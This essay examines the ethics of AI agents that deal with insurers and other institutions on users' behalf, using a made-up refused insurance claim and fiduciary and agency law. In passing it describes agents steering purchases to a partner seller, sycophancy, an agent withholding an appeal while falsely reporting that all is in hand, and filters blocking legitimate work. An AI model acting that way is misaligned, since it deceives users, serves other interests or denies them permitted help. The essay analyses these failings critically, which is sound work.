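# The ethics of AI agents that act for people in dealing with institutions

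## The user, the agent and the institution

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal for someone over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. People now use them to deal with institutions such as insurers, public offices, courts, shops, publishers and scientific journals. An agent can find and explain the rule that governs a housing benefit, or it can fill in the application. People who hand over such work let the agent read some of what institutions write and write some of what institutions receive. The ethical questions concern what the agent owes the person it works for, what it owes the institution, and how its reports can mislead either of them.

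Definitions of an agent vary little. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) describes language model agents as systems that plan and execute complex digital tasks with limited human input, and the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) uses much the same terms. Writers usually contrast agents with generative AI, which produces a text or a picture on request and then stops. *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert), a summary of a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, presents the difference as one of degree. It uses four measures from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: how independently a system acts, how large its effects are, how complicated its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can do. A thermostat scores low on all four and a self-driving car much higher. A chatbot scores lower when it answers a question about an insurance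 letter than when it logs in to the insurer's website and files an appeal, even if the user types into the same window both times.

Four parties take part. The user is the person for whom the agent gathers, interprets, writes or acts. The institution is the body the user needs to deal with, and the agent works between them. The developer is the company that trains and configures the agent and can revise it later. The user and the institution need not deal with the developer during a task, but it has already made many of the decisions that shape the agent's work, including which tools the agent has, which requests it refuses and when it stops to ask. Sometimes a second firm makes some of these decisions, such as a shop that builds its own agent on a model it rents from an AI company.

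### A refused claim

Mara is an invented policyholder whose insurer refuses to pay $1,400 for a knee scan because it has no documentation of six weeks of physiotherapy. In its letter, the insurer gives her 180 days to appeal and says a doctor's note may be enough. Her agent reads the letter, explains it to her and can reply for her.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a similar real case. Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, had an insurer that refused a therapy his clinician had recommended. He had ChatGPT find studies, trials and case reports and turn them into a literature review with citations. He used the review to support his appeal and won approval through arbitration. OpenAI is promoting its own product here, and one success doesn't establish how often such appeals succeed, but the case is an example of the work people already give to AI.

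The agent finds what an institution has published or sent, then selects, summarises and interprets it for the user. It also deals with the institution on the user's behalf by applying, buying, appealing or complaining. Kaplan's literature review is a mixed case, since ChatGPT did research and drafting for an appeal that was still his own.

Inward use is far more common than the use of agents that act, as far as anyone has measured. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey from February of that year, 42% of US adults said they use chatbots to search for information. Much of that has nothing to do with institutions, so the figure is a rough upper limit. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 18% called agents a good idea. The two surveys asked different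 questions, so the exact size of the gap means little. From its own data, OpenAI counts 1.6 to 1.9 million ChatGPT messages (not users) a week about insurance, on matters from comparing plans to handling claims.

### Inward: from the letter to Mara

A language model on its own only produces text. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, explains how developers turn one into an agent, with the model as its control centre. They train the model to produce calls to other programs, such as a search engine, a calculator or a browser, when useful. The model evaluates the result the program returns, then repeats the call, varies it or goes on to the next step. The model has no memory beyond its context window, the stretch of text it can work on at one time, so developers often also connect it to an outside store of documents.

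With Mara's letter the loop might run like this:

1. **Fetching.** Mara asks why the insurer won't pay. The agent opens her email or her online account, using access that she has granted, and retrieves the letter. It may also look for the policy, for earlier letters, or for bills from a physiotherapist. Mara did not tell it how far to search.
2. **Selecting.** The text of the letter enters the context window. The agent picks out the sum, the reason, the deadline and the remedy, and drops whatever it classes as boilerplate.
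3. **Restating.** It puts the selected points into shorter and plainer words, in some order. A summary that opens with the refusal leaves a different impression from one that opens with the doctor's note, and both can be accurate.
4. **Interpreting.** It tells Mara what the letter means for her. The insurer complains of missing documentation, which is compatible with Mara having done all six weeks of physiotherapy and with her having done none. The agent can ask her, leave the point open, or guess.

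Each step calls for discretion, meaning a choice that neither Mara nor the developer fixed in advance. The developer will have given general guidance, perhaps that summaries should be brief and mention deadlines, but it has never seen this letter. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) holds that a system itself exercises power, in addition to the companies behind it, when it makes decisions that its makers could not foresee or control and that materially affect people's options or beliefs. He adds that this does not make the system morally responsible for anything.

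### Outward: from Mara to the insurer

The loop is the same when the agent answers the letter, except that some of its tools now change things outside the conversation. The agent first makes a plan. It could ask the doctor for a note and send it with two lines of explanation, write a full appeal that argues from the terms of the policy, or advise Mara to telephone or to pay. The agent is already exercising discretion when it chooses among these, and Mara may see only the option it picked.

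Next it gathers material, which might mean messaging the doctor's office and searching Mara's calendar for physiotherapy appointments. This takes a good deal of access. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* lists personal information, accounts and payment details among the things a consumer agent may need, along with permission to make decisions or purchases. Then the agent writes a draft, deciding which facts to assert, how to handle a gap in the record, and whether to sound conciliatory or threaten a complaint to the regulator. Finally it fills in and submits the insurer's form, reads the confirmation, and waits for a reply that will start the inward work again.

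The developer has to decide when in this sequence the agent stops to ask the user. Lazar observes that users lose much of the benefit of automation if they must authorise every action. Participants in the Balliol symposium made the same point more generally. As Simon and colleagues report it, agents are useful largely because they are autonomous, and the risk tends to grow with the usefulness. The agent could ask only before sending, but by then it has chosen the route, the facts and the tone, and Mara is approving a finished letter. She may also miss a mistake the agent made earlier. If it took "may suffice" to mean "suffices", it will send only a doctor's note, and the draft will look sensible to a user who knows the insurer's letter only from the agent's summary.

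### Three dimensions of intermediaries

People have long dealt with institutions through other people, and an agent resembles some of these intermediaries more than others. Kapoor and colleagues place intermediaries on three scales. The first runs from a representative, which acts on behalf of one party, called a principal, to a go-between, which moves back and forth between two principals. The second is how far the intermediary advances the principal's interests rather than its own or a third party's, and how much value it takes out of the dealings for itself. The third is how far it constitutes the relationship by determining what is possible within it. At the low end of this third scale is a neutral pipe that carries anything put into it.

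They give the lawyer as an example of someone who should be a representative, and the matchmaker and Shakespeare's Iago as examples of go-betweens. They class today's digital platforms, including search, as go-betweens that serve themselves and shape a great deal. The other placements below follow from how the jobs ordinarily work.

| Intermediary | Representative or go-between | Whose interests it advances | How far it shapes the relationship |
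|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Representative | The client's, if she does her duty | Considerably: she chooses the arguments and often does the talking |
| Court interpreter | Go-between | Neither speaker's; she serves the proceedings | As little as possible |
| Estate agent | Usually the seller's representative, often a go-between in practice | The seller's, and her own in closing a sale | Moderately: she picks who views the house and how to present an offer |
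| Search engine | Go-between | Largely those of the company that runs it | Strongly: its ranking affects who finds whom |
| AI agent | Looks like the user's representative | Depends on who controls it and how they earn money | Strongly, in most uses |

The three dimensions are separate because they can vary independently. A lawyer who drags out a case for the fees still represents one client but no longer serves that client's interests. An interpreter is harder to classify. Two people without a common language depend on her for every word, so in one sense she makes the conversation possible, yet a good interpreter adds nothing of her own. Lazar's account allows for this, since it holds that any intermediary that conveys communication partly constitutes the relationship, but that some are passive conduits while others actively shape what they convey.

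Lazar is mainly interested in active intermediaries, which he calls algorithmic intermediaries. These are the computational systems that connect people, such as social media, online shops, search engines and ChatGPT. They can monitor a relationship as it happens and intervene immediately, for one person or for billions. Lazar contrasts their power with that of laws and physical spaces, which he calls extrinsic. Extrinsic power acts on a relationship from outside, and a person can usually break a law and risk the penalty. Intermediary power shapes the relationship from within, so someone who can reach an institution only through an intermediary cannot do anything the intermediary has no function for.

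He distinguishes three ways in which such systems affect power, and Mara's case involves all three. The first is power over the people at either end, since the agent affects what Mara believes about her chances and which replies she considers. The second is power between them. With an agent, Mara may contest a refusal she would otherwise have let go, and the insurer loses any protection her weariness gave it. The third is power through many such dealings, which over time can alter the institutions themselves. For agents, this third kind is the most speculative. Some at the Balliol symposium thought it plausible that much of the internet will come to serve agents first and human readers second, and an insurer that expected software to read its letters might well write them differently.

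If the insurer used a model to help its staff assess Mara's claim, the model would not be an intermediary under Lazar's definition, because it would provide analysis for the insurer's own decision and carry nothing from one party to another.

Mara would call her agent her representative, and it takes instructions from her. Whether it advances her interests depends on its design. Kapoor and colleagues describe a continuum from platform agents, which a platform company controls for its own benefit, to agent advocates, which serve only their users. Design makes less difference on the remaining dimension, because even an agent wholly devoted to Mara would select what to tell her from the letter and choose the words of the reply. Kapoor and colleagues want users to be able to see and control what their agents do. That would help users who check, but people use agents largely to avoid having to.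 An agent can therefore be loyal to its user and still determine most of what passes between her and the institution.

### Questions the case raises

The sum is small and the letter is routine, but it is hard to say how Mara's agent should behave. Does it owe her only competent service, or the duties of a fiduciary, someone who has undertaken to use discretion in another's interest? If its developer would earn a commission from a lender willing to finance the $1,400, should the agent mention the loan at all? If it tells her that a doctor's note will settle the matter, has it simplified the letter or misreported it? Is it manipulation to stress the deadline until she is alarmed enough to appeal, even if she needs to appeal?

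The insurer may also let Mara use its website but forbid her agent to do so. A similar conflict has already reached an American court in Amazon v. Perplexity, a lawsuit over an AI shopping agent. If Mara missed two of the six weeks and wants a letter that doesn't mention them, may the agent write it? If she approves the appeal without having read the refusal or the reply, it is unclear what she has agreed to. And if the agent misfiles the letter and the 180 days run out, should the loss fall on Mara, the developer, or an insurer that knew it was dealing with software?

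## Loyalty to the user

When an agent decides what to tell Mara about her insurer's letter and what to tell the insurer in reply, it makes many choices that she will never check. She hopes it makes them for her benefit, and the usual word for this is loyalty. In everyday speech, loyalty includes affection and sticking by people in trouble, but lawyers and philosophers who write about intermediaries use the word more narrowly.

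Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, takes his definition of loyalty from the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers. Loyalty requires a fiduciary to act in the beneficiary's interests and not to put her own interests or a third party's ahead of them. A loyal lawyer can still charge a fee, take other clients and refuse to work on Sundays, but she can't push her client into a settlement because the other side has promised her work.

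*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists some of the conduct that loyalty prohibits under American agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others. Agents may not take a material benefit from deals they make for the principal (the person they act for), support the other side in those deals, or compete with the principal. They also may not use the principal's property or confidential information for themselves or anyone else.

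### Obedience, helpfulness, care and flattery

Agency law separates loyalty from obedience, the duty to do what the principal says. The two duties differ because instructions have gaps. If Mara tells her agent to "deal with this letter", it could send the insurer her medical records and pass a copy to its developer for training the next model without disobeying her. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, explains that loyalty governs such gaps. An agent may not exploit an ambiguity in its instructions for its own benefit or a third party's without the principal's consent. Without that duty, users would have to write long, laborious instructions to rule out every abuse in advance.

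AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) use a hypothetical purchase to show why helpfulness is no substitute for loyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. By the usual standard the agent has helped, because the user gets the item within budget and sees nothing wrong. But the user has unknowingly paid $25 more than necessary, and a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

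Care is a matter of competence. An agent that reads Mara's 180 days as 18 has failed in care, even though nobody gained from the mistake. Kolt argues that human agents often do damage because they have bad motives, while AI agents often do it because they can't do the task, particularly if it differs from anything in their training data. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, since a ban on secret commissions wouldn't stop an agent from misreading a deadline.

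Flattery is the easiest of these to mistake for loyalty. Suppose Mara says the insurer is being outrageous, and the agent replies that she is certain to win. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. People like agreement, so models learn to agree with them, which is called sycophancy. In Lange's view, using users' satisfaction as an imperfect measure of their interests is initially a problem of competence. It can become disloyalty if the developer knows the measure fails and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Mara couldn't tell from the agent's reply whether the problem was incompetence or disloyalty.

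### Instructions, wishes and interests

Suppose Mara is angry and wants to send her appeal today to be done with it. The insurer refused her claim because documentation was missing, so an appeal without the doctor's note would probably be refused too. She has 180 days to appeal, and waiting two weeks for the note would do her little harm.

Political theorists have long argued about a similar problem with elected representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives the standard distinction between delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed preferences, and trustees, who follow their own understanding of what is best. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, is the classic trustee. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that for Burke an interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality", so a wise representative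 could in principle discover it without asking the people whose interest it is.

A delegate agent would send Mara's appeal this afternoon, while a trustee agent would wait for the note. A third kind of agent would serve her wishes, treating the instruction as evidence of what she wants, which is presumably to have the scan paid for with as little trouble as possible. Agency law tends to favor this approach. Kolt cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules, under which agents must reasonably infer what the principal wants done and sometimes go back and ask. But an agent can infer wishes wrongly too. For example, Mara might have had a bad month and would gladly accept worse odds to stop thinking about the claim.

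According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin thought that representatives must be free to act on their understanding of people's interests and that the people must be able to hold them to account. She therefore did not choose between the delegate and trustee models of representation. She recommended that citizens judge representatives by the reasons they give for going against their constituents' preferences. The encyclopedia objects that she never adequately explains how anyone is to identify objective interests. This gap is serious for an AI agent because the developer is likely to fill it with a general theory of what users need, formed without knowledge of the individual user.

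The agent has an advantage over a member of parliament, who can't consult a whole constituency before each vote and mostly gives reasons afterwards. The agent has one principal and can explain its reasons to her before it acts. It can tell her that the insurer wants a document she doesn't have yet, that the document may settle the matter, and that there are months left to appeal. If she still wants to appeal today, the agent should send the appeal. It could request the document at the same time and offer to forward it later, which would give her much of the benefit of waiting. It should not hold the appeal back and report that everything is in hand. Doing so would be disobedient and dishonest, though not disloyal in the strict sense, since the agent would not be putting anyone else's interests ahead of hers.

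Mara would lose much of the benefit of delegating if the agent asked her about everything, so it needs to judge when to ask. The best times are before steps that are hard to undo and steps where its interpretation departs from the user's words. Waiting for the note is such a departure, so the agent should ask about it, but it can order the paragraphs of the appeal without asking. Kolt describes a technical proposal to train agents to stay uncertain about their principals' goals. Such agents are more likely to ask because they don't treat their first interpretation as settled.

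### Lange's argument for fiduciary duties

So far the agent itself has figured as the party that is loyal or disloyal. Lange moves attention to the developer. Every feature of an assistant is one that the developer chose, maintains and can revise, so a relationship between developer and user runs alongside the one between user and software. He argues that the developer's side of it is often fiduciary. His argument has four premises:

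1. **Discretion.** Developers exercise continuing control over interests central to users' welfare. Lange lists cognitive integrity, mental health, the capacity to make decisions, time and attention.
2. **Vulnerability.** Users can't adequately protect themselves against the developer's choices. They have no access to training data, evaluations or plans for revision, and can't verify whose interests the system serves. They can change a setting or leave, but neither protects them from choices the developer makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare.
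3. **Reliance.** Over weeks and months users put more into the system, including personal information, a history of conversations and their own customisations. The more they put in, the more they depend on the developer's good judgment.
4. **Undertaking.** Through the system's design, the developer undertakes to act in the user's interest, and the user reasonably relies on this.

From these he concludes that the developer owes the user fiduciary duties.

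The undertaking makes the relationship fiduciary. Lange points out that an employer has a great deal of discretion over interests central to an employee's welfare, yet employment is not a fiduciary relationship. Some relationships, such as trusteeship, carry fiduciary duties from the moment someone enters them. Others become fiduciary through the way they develop, and he places AI assistants in this second group. An assistant built for advice or support expresses attentiveness and concern for Mara's interests in every conversation, inviting her to rely on it, even though no developer signs a promise to put her first.

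Lange uses three indicators of how strong an undertaking is: what the system is for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long and continuously the developer designed it to be used. Once a deployment reaches the threshold, all the duties apply, though they demand more of a companion app than of an office assistant. He thinks a general-purpose assistant in ordinary use meets all three indicators if someone has relied on it for months, given it custom instructions and entrusted it with personal context.

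If Mara has used her agent in this way, the argument covers her. If she installed it this morning to deal with one letter, she has built up little reliance on it, and Lange contrasts the systems he has in mind with single-session tools. Yet the same $1,400 is at stake, and she is no better able to check the agent's work. Lange could reply that a product sold for contesting insurance refusals invites serious reliance from the first day. That seems right, but then the argument depends almost entirely on the undertaking, and the months of reliance add little to it. The argument is still incomplete for one-off errands.

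### The four duties

The duties themselves come from existing work on fiduciaries in law and business ethics. The examples on the right apply them to Mara.

| Duty | What it requires of the developer | Mara's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | To use its control over the system in users' interests, and not let its commercial interests override them | The developer does not tune the agent to prolong disputes because worried users keep coming back |
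| Care | To bring competent judgment to decisions that affect users, and to acquire the knowledge this takes | The developer checks whether its agents regularly misread insurers' deadlines |
| Good faith | To use its authority, including the power to revise the system, for purposes consistent with the relationship and with users' reasonable expectations | The developer does not retrain the agent to discourage appeals because it thinks people complain too much |
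| Candour | To disclose material facts that users need, at the start and whenever they change | The developer tells Mara before an update changes when the agent seeks her approval |

Care includes a duty to investigate. Mara sees one letter, while a developer can see patterns across many users. In Lange's view, a developer breaches this duty if it could detect an accumulating harm but doesn't look, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. He concedes that a company has to observe users more closely to detect what they can't see.

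Lange separates good faith from loyalty with the case of a company that decides people would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. The company expects engagement to fall, announces the change and its reasons in advance, and goes ahead. It has been loyal and candid, since it isn't pursuing its own profit and has hidden nothing. Lange still thinks it acts wrongly, because people who had set up the assistant to work in a certain way never authorised the company to remake it around its own idea of their good. He compares the company to a trustee who invests competently and profitably but lets her ideology drive the management. He permits revisions that the law requires or that protect third parties, if those are the real reasons for them.

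A developer that imposes its own theory of what is good for users repeats the trustee's mistake about Mara's appeal across a whole user base. The duty to avoid this is the hardest to apply. Suppose the developer discovers that its agent flatters people and retrains it to be franker. Lange treats the optimisation behind sycophancy as a breach of loyalty and the flattery as a breach of candour, so the developer ought to fix it. But some users liked the old manner, and to them the fix looks much like the company imposing its theory of what is good for them. Lange admits that the developer still has to judge whether users are right about what they prefer or have misread themselves. He would have independent reviewers examine such judgments.

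On candour, he cites some data from a study by De Freitas and colleagues of an AI companion that changed markedly after an update the company had not disclosed. The share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold. People attached to a companion are a special group, so the figure is weak evidence about someone using an agent for paperwork. For other kinds of assistant, he mentions the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025, which OpenAI withdrew.

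### Breach without harm

Lange also holds that a developer can breach loyalty without harming anyone. His example is a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. The venture succeeds and the beneficiaries gain, but she had already wronged them when she invested, because of the basis on which she made the decision.

Suppose Mara's agent recommends a long written appeal over a telephone call because its developer earns more when people spend longer in the app, and the appeal succeeds. Mara still has grounds for complaint, even if someone who cares only about results would deny it, because she asked for a judgment about her claim and got one based partly on the developer's revenue. She also has no reason to trust the next recommendation, since she can't tell when her interests and the developer's will diverge. A rule against only harmful conflicts would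 be hard to enforce in any case, because to show that she had lost something, Mara would have to know what an unconflicted agent would have advised, and she has no such agent for comparison. Kolt makes a related point in calling the function of fiduciary obligations prophylactic, since they aim to expose conflicts before anyone exploits them.

Lange says flatly that a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty, which would seem to condemn every business, since any company wants its customers to come back. Yet he also says that loyalty does not require a developer to have no commercial interest in engagement. The two statements are consistent if the breach lies in letting the interest influence judgment, not merely in having it. Lange believes commercial assistants often commit this breach, because their developers also optimise for engagement. He supports this factual claim about how companies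 train their systems with published research on sycophancy and incentives, not with any developer's own records. What a developer must do about a conflict, from removing it to stopping the activity, is a separate question.

### Can the terms of service remove the duty?

A developer can try to disclaim by contract whatever its design seems to promise. According to Lange, the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel hold that fiduciary duties are default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained over the matter. People can normally replace a default by agreeing on something else, so this theory would support the developer. Lange does not decide whether the theory is right. He says his argument requires only that the duties are owed to the person whose interests depend on the fiduciary's discretion, and that they go beyond the terms the parties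 actually agreed on.

Easterbrook and Fischel could accept both points, since a default term also goes beyond what the parties wrote down. The disagreement is about whether Mara can waive the duty with a click. Lange says that courts applying fiduciary doctrine typically treat undertakings of this kind as binding even when the contract disavows them. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, gives a much less optimistic account, in which American courts generally let contracts modify fiduciary duties if the principal consents, and companies use terms of service to narrow what users can claim. Courts may refuse to enforce terms that abolish good faith, but the standard is vague and a challenge is expensive. Statutes give some professionals, such as California's licensed talent agents, duties that no contract can waive, but no such statute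 covers most of the work that people give to AI agents.

Ethically, the contract theory weakens the duty of loyalty less than it first seems to. A user who really bargained would hardly agree to let her agent quietly favor other people's interests unless she got a discount, so the hypothetical bargain produces something close to loyalty. The theory does imply that an informed user could give up her claim to loyalty in exchange for a cheaper service, and that is not obviously wrong. But people who click through terms of service are rarely informed in this way.

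### Users and shareholders

In the 2010s the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating large online platforms as "information fiduciaries". As Pozen (2019) summarises his argument in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, ordinary people depend on companies such as Facebook and Google and are very vulnerable to them, so the law should impose on these companies the special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that it already imposes on doctors and lawyers. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill to give online service providers this status, according to ProMarket.

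Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) attacked the proposal, and its best-known objection is about divided loyalty. Unlike most doctors and lawyers, a public company has shareholders, and its directors already owe them fiduciary duties. What is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen expected the users to lose in those cases. They also feared that the fiduciary label would make people complacent about the platforms' power and draw attention away from stronger regulation.

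*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), a long law review reply, argues that Khan and Pozen "significantly overstate the threat" from corporate and fiduciary law, in the words of a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. One argument for this view is that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty of loyalty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders, as safety law does. Shareholders in companies that manage other people's money already face such limits.

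This answers the legal part of the objection better than the commercial part. A duty that cuts into a company's main source of income will face constant pressure, whatever the courts say. The strength of that pressure depends on how the company earns its money. Khan and Pozen wrote about businesses that collect, analyse and sell personal data, and an agent funded by advertisers or merchants is in much the same position. If Mara pays a monthly fee, her interests and the developer's are closer, though the developer still gains from keeping her subscribed.

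Lange answers partly by claiming less than Balkin. He limits his account to extended use of AI assistants and offers it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. He proposes structural measures, such as separating the staff responsible for engagement from the staff who design what affects users. He also acknowledges that a developer could adopt a few of these measures, claim compliance and leave the underlying conflict unresolved, which is close to what Khan and Pozen feared.

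### Can software be loyal?

In *AI agents* (2025), an interview for his university, LMU Munich, Lange calls the word "agent" misleading because it suggests a degree of autonomy or even intention that these systems don't have. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the word is also misleading in law, because an AI system can't form an agreement, own property or lose a licence, and so can't take on a legal duty. Agency law assumes that agents are self-interested people and uses the threat of liability to keep them loyal, but that threat has no effect on a model.

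The paper's more interesting argument is about divided control. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third may wrap it in its own instructions, and the user speaks last. The system has no natural state apart from these layers of rules, so it can't give undivided loyalty to any one of the parties. The paper concludes that only the company providing the service can plausibly be the user's agent in law, and that it would have to answer for everything the software does. (It has its own doubts about how well this would work.)

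Some of this depends on whether "loyal" describes motives or conduct. If it describes motives, software without them can't be loyal or disloyal. The paper implies a little more certainty than there is that current models have no motives at all, since Kolt was already reporting "limited (though growing)" evidence of self-interested behaviour in AI agents in early 2025. If "loyal" describes conduct, it applies to Mara's agent without any theory of the agent's mind, and a tester could check whether the agent's recommendations put someone else's interests ahead of hers. But whoever holds a duty must be able to accept it, organise work around it and answer for failing in it, and for now only a person or a company can.

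When control is divided among firms, Lange assigns each firm duties based on what it controls. A firm that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in how it sets them, and a firm that controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith. Firms that share control share the duties. This is sensible as ethics, but in practice Mara may not know how many firms are involved.

The rule of good faith in revisions doesn't apply when nobody has continuing control of the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model at home. Lange leaves such models outside his account, understandably, since a developer that can no longer alter Mara's copy has no authority over it to abuse. Mara is still vulnerable, though. If the company trained the model to favour a certain lender, the copy on her laptop will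 keep doing so for as long as she uses it, and she can't find this out by looking at the weights. The developer made that choice before she began using the model, when it had full discretion. It seems reasonable to say that it owed loyalty to future users at that point, even if nothing further binds it afterwards, though such a duty looks more like a manufacturer's than a trustee's.

### Agency law and the browser

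Two other grounds for loyalty don't require months of reliance. Agency law, which Riedl and Desai apply to online shopping, creates the duty when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under her control. The duty can cover a single errand. If someone sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not bill the full amount and keep the difference, even if the two met that morning.

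Riedl and Desai do not claim that software is an agent in this sense. They use the law as a guide to what developers have left out, and propose training AI agents for loyalty and for disclosing whom they act for, as well as for the usual three qualities. They hope companies will adopt this as good practice before regulators or courts require it. But training can't remove a deal between the company and a seller. The company would have to train its agent to act against the deal or give the deal up.

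Kolt is more cautious about how far the law carries over to AI agents. Pay and penalties steer human agents because humans want money, but an AI agent maximises whatever its developer built it to maximise. He remarks that translating loyalty into a form an AI agent can follow is, on some level, the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue their goals reliably and safely. He describes some partial translations, including a duty to tell users of facts that might create a conflict of interest and a presumption of disloyalty. Under that presumption, the agent would have to explain how its actions promote the user's interests unless someone rebutted the presumption. This would help Mara, who cannot prove disloyalty herself, but an agent that can deceive her about its conduct can also give her a false explanation.

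The web's technical standards call a browser a "user agent", meaning software that acts for a person online. The privacy principles of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of those standards, list loyalty among a user agent's duties, and the technologist Robin Berjon has argued that browsers owe their users fiduciary duties. On this view, a program that stands between someone and the web, and sees everything she does there, should serve her because of that role, however briefly she has used it and whoever wrote it. The duty would therefore cover Mara's one-off errand and the model on her laptop, both of which are difficult cases for Lange.

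The claim is weaker in other respects. A standards body can't award damages. A browser also has far less discretion than an agent, since it mostly displays the page that the insurer sent, while Mara's agent decides which parts of the page she hears about. The most widely used browser, Chrome, belongs to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, so calling a browser a user agent has not prevented its developer from having competing interests. The browser tradition makes clear whom the software is for, and agency law adds detailed rules and a possible remedy. Neither has much on a developer's power to change the product later, which Lange's account handles best.

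### Fiduciary design

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, turns the idea into advice for designers. Companies give conversational agents a human manner that suggests they understand users and are competent to advise them, and he argues that systems designed to act like advisers acquire an adviser's responsibilities. Under his proposal, an agent would disclose conflicts of interest during the conversation. A platform funded by payday lenders would disclose that funding when a user asked about small-business loans, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, could remind users that it is unlikely to be neutral about Musk. The agent would not pass on personal information without explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. It would also admit uncertainty and gently challenge a user's impulses, even if this somewhat reduced engagement.

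Erickson anticipates three criticisms. The first is that a tool can't owe duties. He answers that the companies that design and deploy it can, a view the other authors share. The second is that the duties may not be feasible, and he points out that doctors and law firms manage. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because licensing boards can stop doctors and lawyers from practising. The third is that a fiduciary agent would overrule its user. Erickson says that it could refuse egregious requests and still tell someone about vaping, with a warning, but he doesn't say how to draw the line between the two.

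The paper is a five-page provocation and reports no experiment. It cites other people's work on sycophancy and on chatbots that encouraged delusions, which is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't test whether a fiduciary design would reduce that problem. Erickson's suggestion that disclosing conflicts might strengthen trust in the long run is plausible but untested. A study could check it by comparing users who see such disclosures with users who don't.

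### Limits from within

A loyal agent need not do everything its principal wants. Riedl and Desai write that the principal's authority never supersedes the law, and the loyalty they would train into agents has an exception for illegal acts. If Mara asks her agent to forge the doctor's note, it does not betray her by refusing. *Agents Aren't Agents* illustrates this with a house seller who wants an estate agent to conceal a crack. A human agent refuses partly because she fears losing her licence. A model without safeguards writes the false description, and the paper borrows the term "AI henchmen" for systems this loyal. Some of the divided control that the paper criticises is therefore desirable. But developers' rules do not always match the law, and safety filters sometimes block legitimate actions. A filter that stopped Mara's agent from sending her own physiotherapy records to her insurer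 would frustrate her and protect nobody. The agent's duty to be honest with the insurer is a separate limit, and may be stricter than the law.

The other limit is the user's own values. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that buys the more expensive of two identical phonographs because its seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent learned in training. They consider this disloyal, since the buyer pays for somebody else's principles. But if the buyer shares those principles, an agent that knows this and buys the cheaper phonograph has served her badly. Their description of loyalty as maximising the principal's benefit is therefore safe only if the principal decides what counts as a benefit. Mara's most effective appeal, for example, might include her complete medical file. If the file also mentions a depression that she doesn't want her insurer to read about, she may prefer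 to risk losing the $1,400.

A user's considered values can differ from what she wants at the moment, so the trustee's position still has some attraction. The danger is that "what she would want on reflection" comes to mean what the developer thinks she should want. Lange's good faith suggests telling the two apart by asking whether she authorised the agent to act against her current wishes. Suppose Mara had told her agent in the spring never to send an angry letter of hers until the next morning. Holding today's angry appeal overnight would then be obedient as well as loyal, even though she is now telling the agent to hurry. If she says she remembers the rule and wants to drop it, the agent should send the appeal.

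## Conflicts of interest in the agent

Mara can seldom tell whether her agent has been loyal, because self-serving advice and an honest mistake look the same to her. She is more likely to find out whether anyone stood to gain from the advice. A conflict of interest is a position in which an intermediary's own interest, or another principal's, could shape a judgment it owes to its principal. An intermediary with a conflict of interest can still give excellent advice. According to Lange, the conflict arises in AI assistants because the developer both has a commercial interest in keeping users engaged and controls the training, persona and memory that shape each reply.

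Suppose the agent gives Mara bad advice by telling her to pay the $1,400 instead of appealing. The agent may have misread the letter, which is an error. It may discourage appeals in general because it learned from forum posts by people who lost theirs. That is a bias, which skews advice in the same direction across many cases, whether or not anyone profits. Or the developer may earn a fee from a lender that would finance the bill. The fee creates a conflict of interest even if it didn't affect the advice, and the conflict would still exist if the agent had told her to appeal.

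A conflict of interest can explain why a bias persists after someone has found it. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) point out that the owners of machine-learning systems usually have no incentive to adopt methods that would reduce bias, and often object that such methods limit their freedom of expression or business. The paper proposes starting from the conflict instead, by treating system and user as players in a game with different aims, and using knowledge of the conflict to protect users from information that would mislead them.

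Removing a bias from the agent doesn't remove the developer's conflict of interest. Lange observes that a developer can correct the agent's behaviour and still have the same interest, control the same features, and make its next decision under the same pressure. An audit that finds the agent's advice sound in March is therefore weak evidence that the version Mara uses in June will also give sound advice.

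### Whose interests compete with the user's

The developer may also profit from keeping users engaged. Lange sees a conflict of interest when the developer trains on measures tied to retention or spending, because these connect decisions about the product to the developer's income. Training on signals that track users' benefit creates no such conflict, since loyalty already requires the developer to pursue that benefit.

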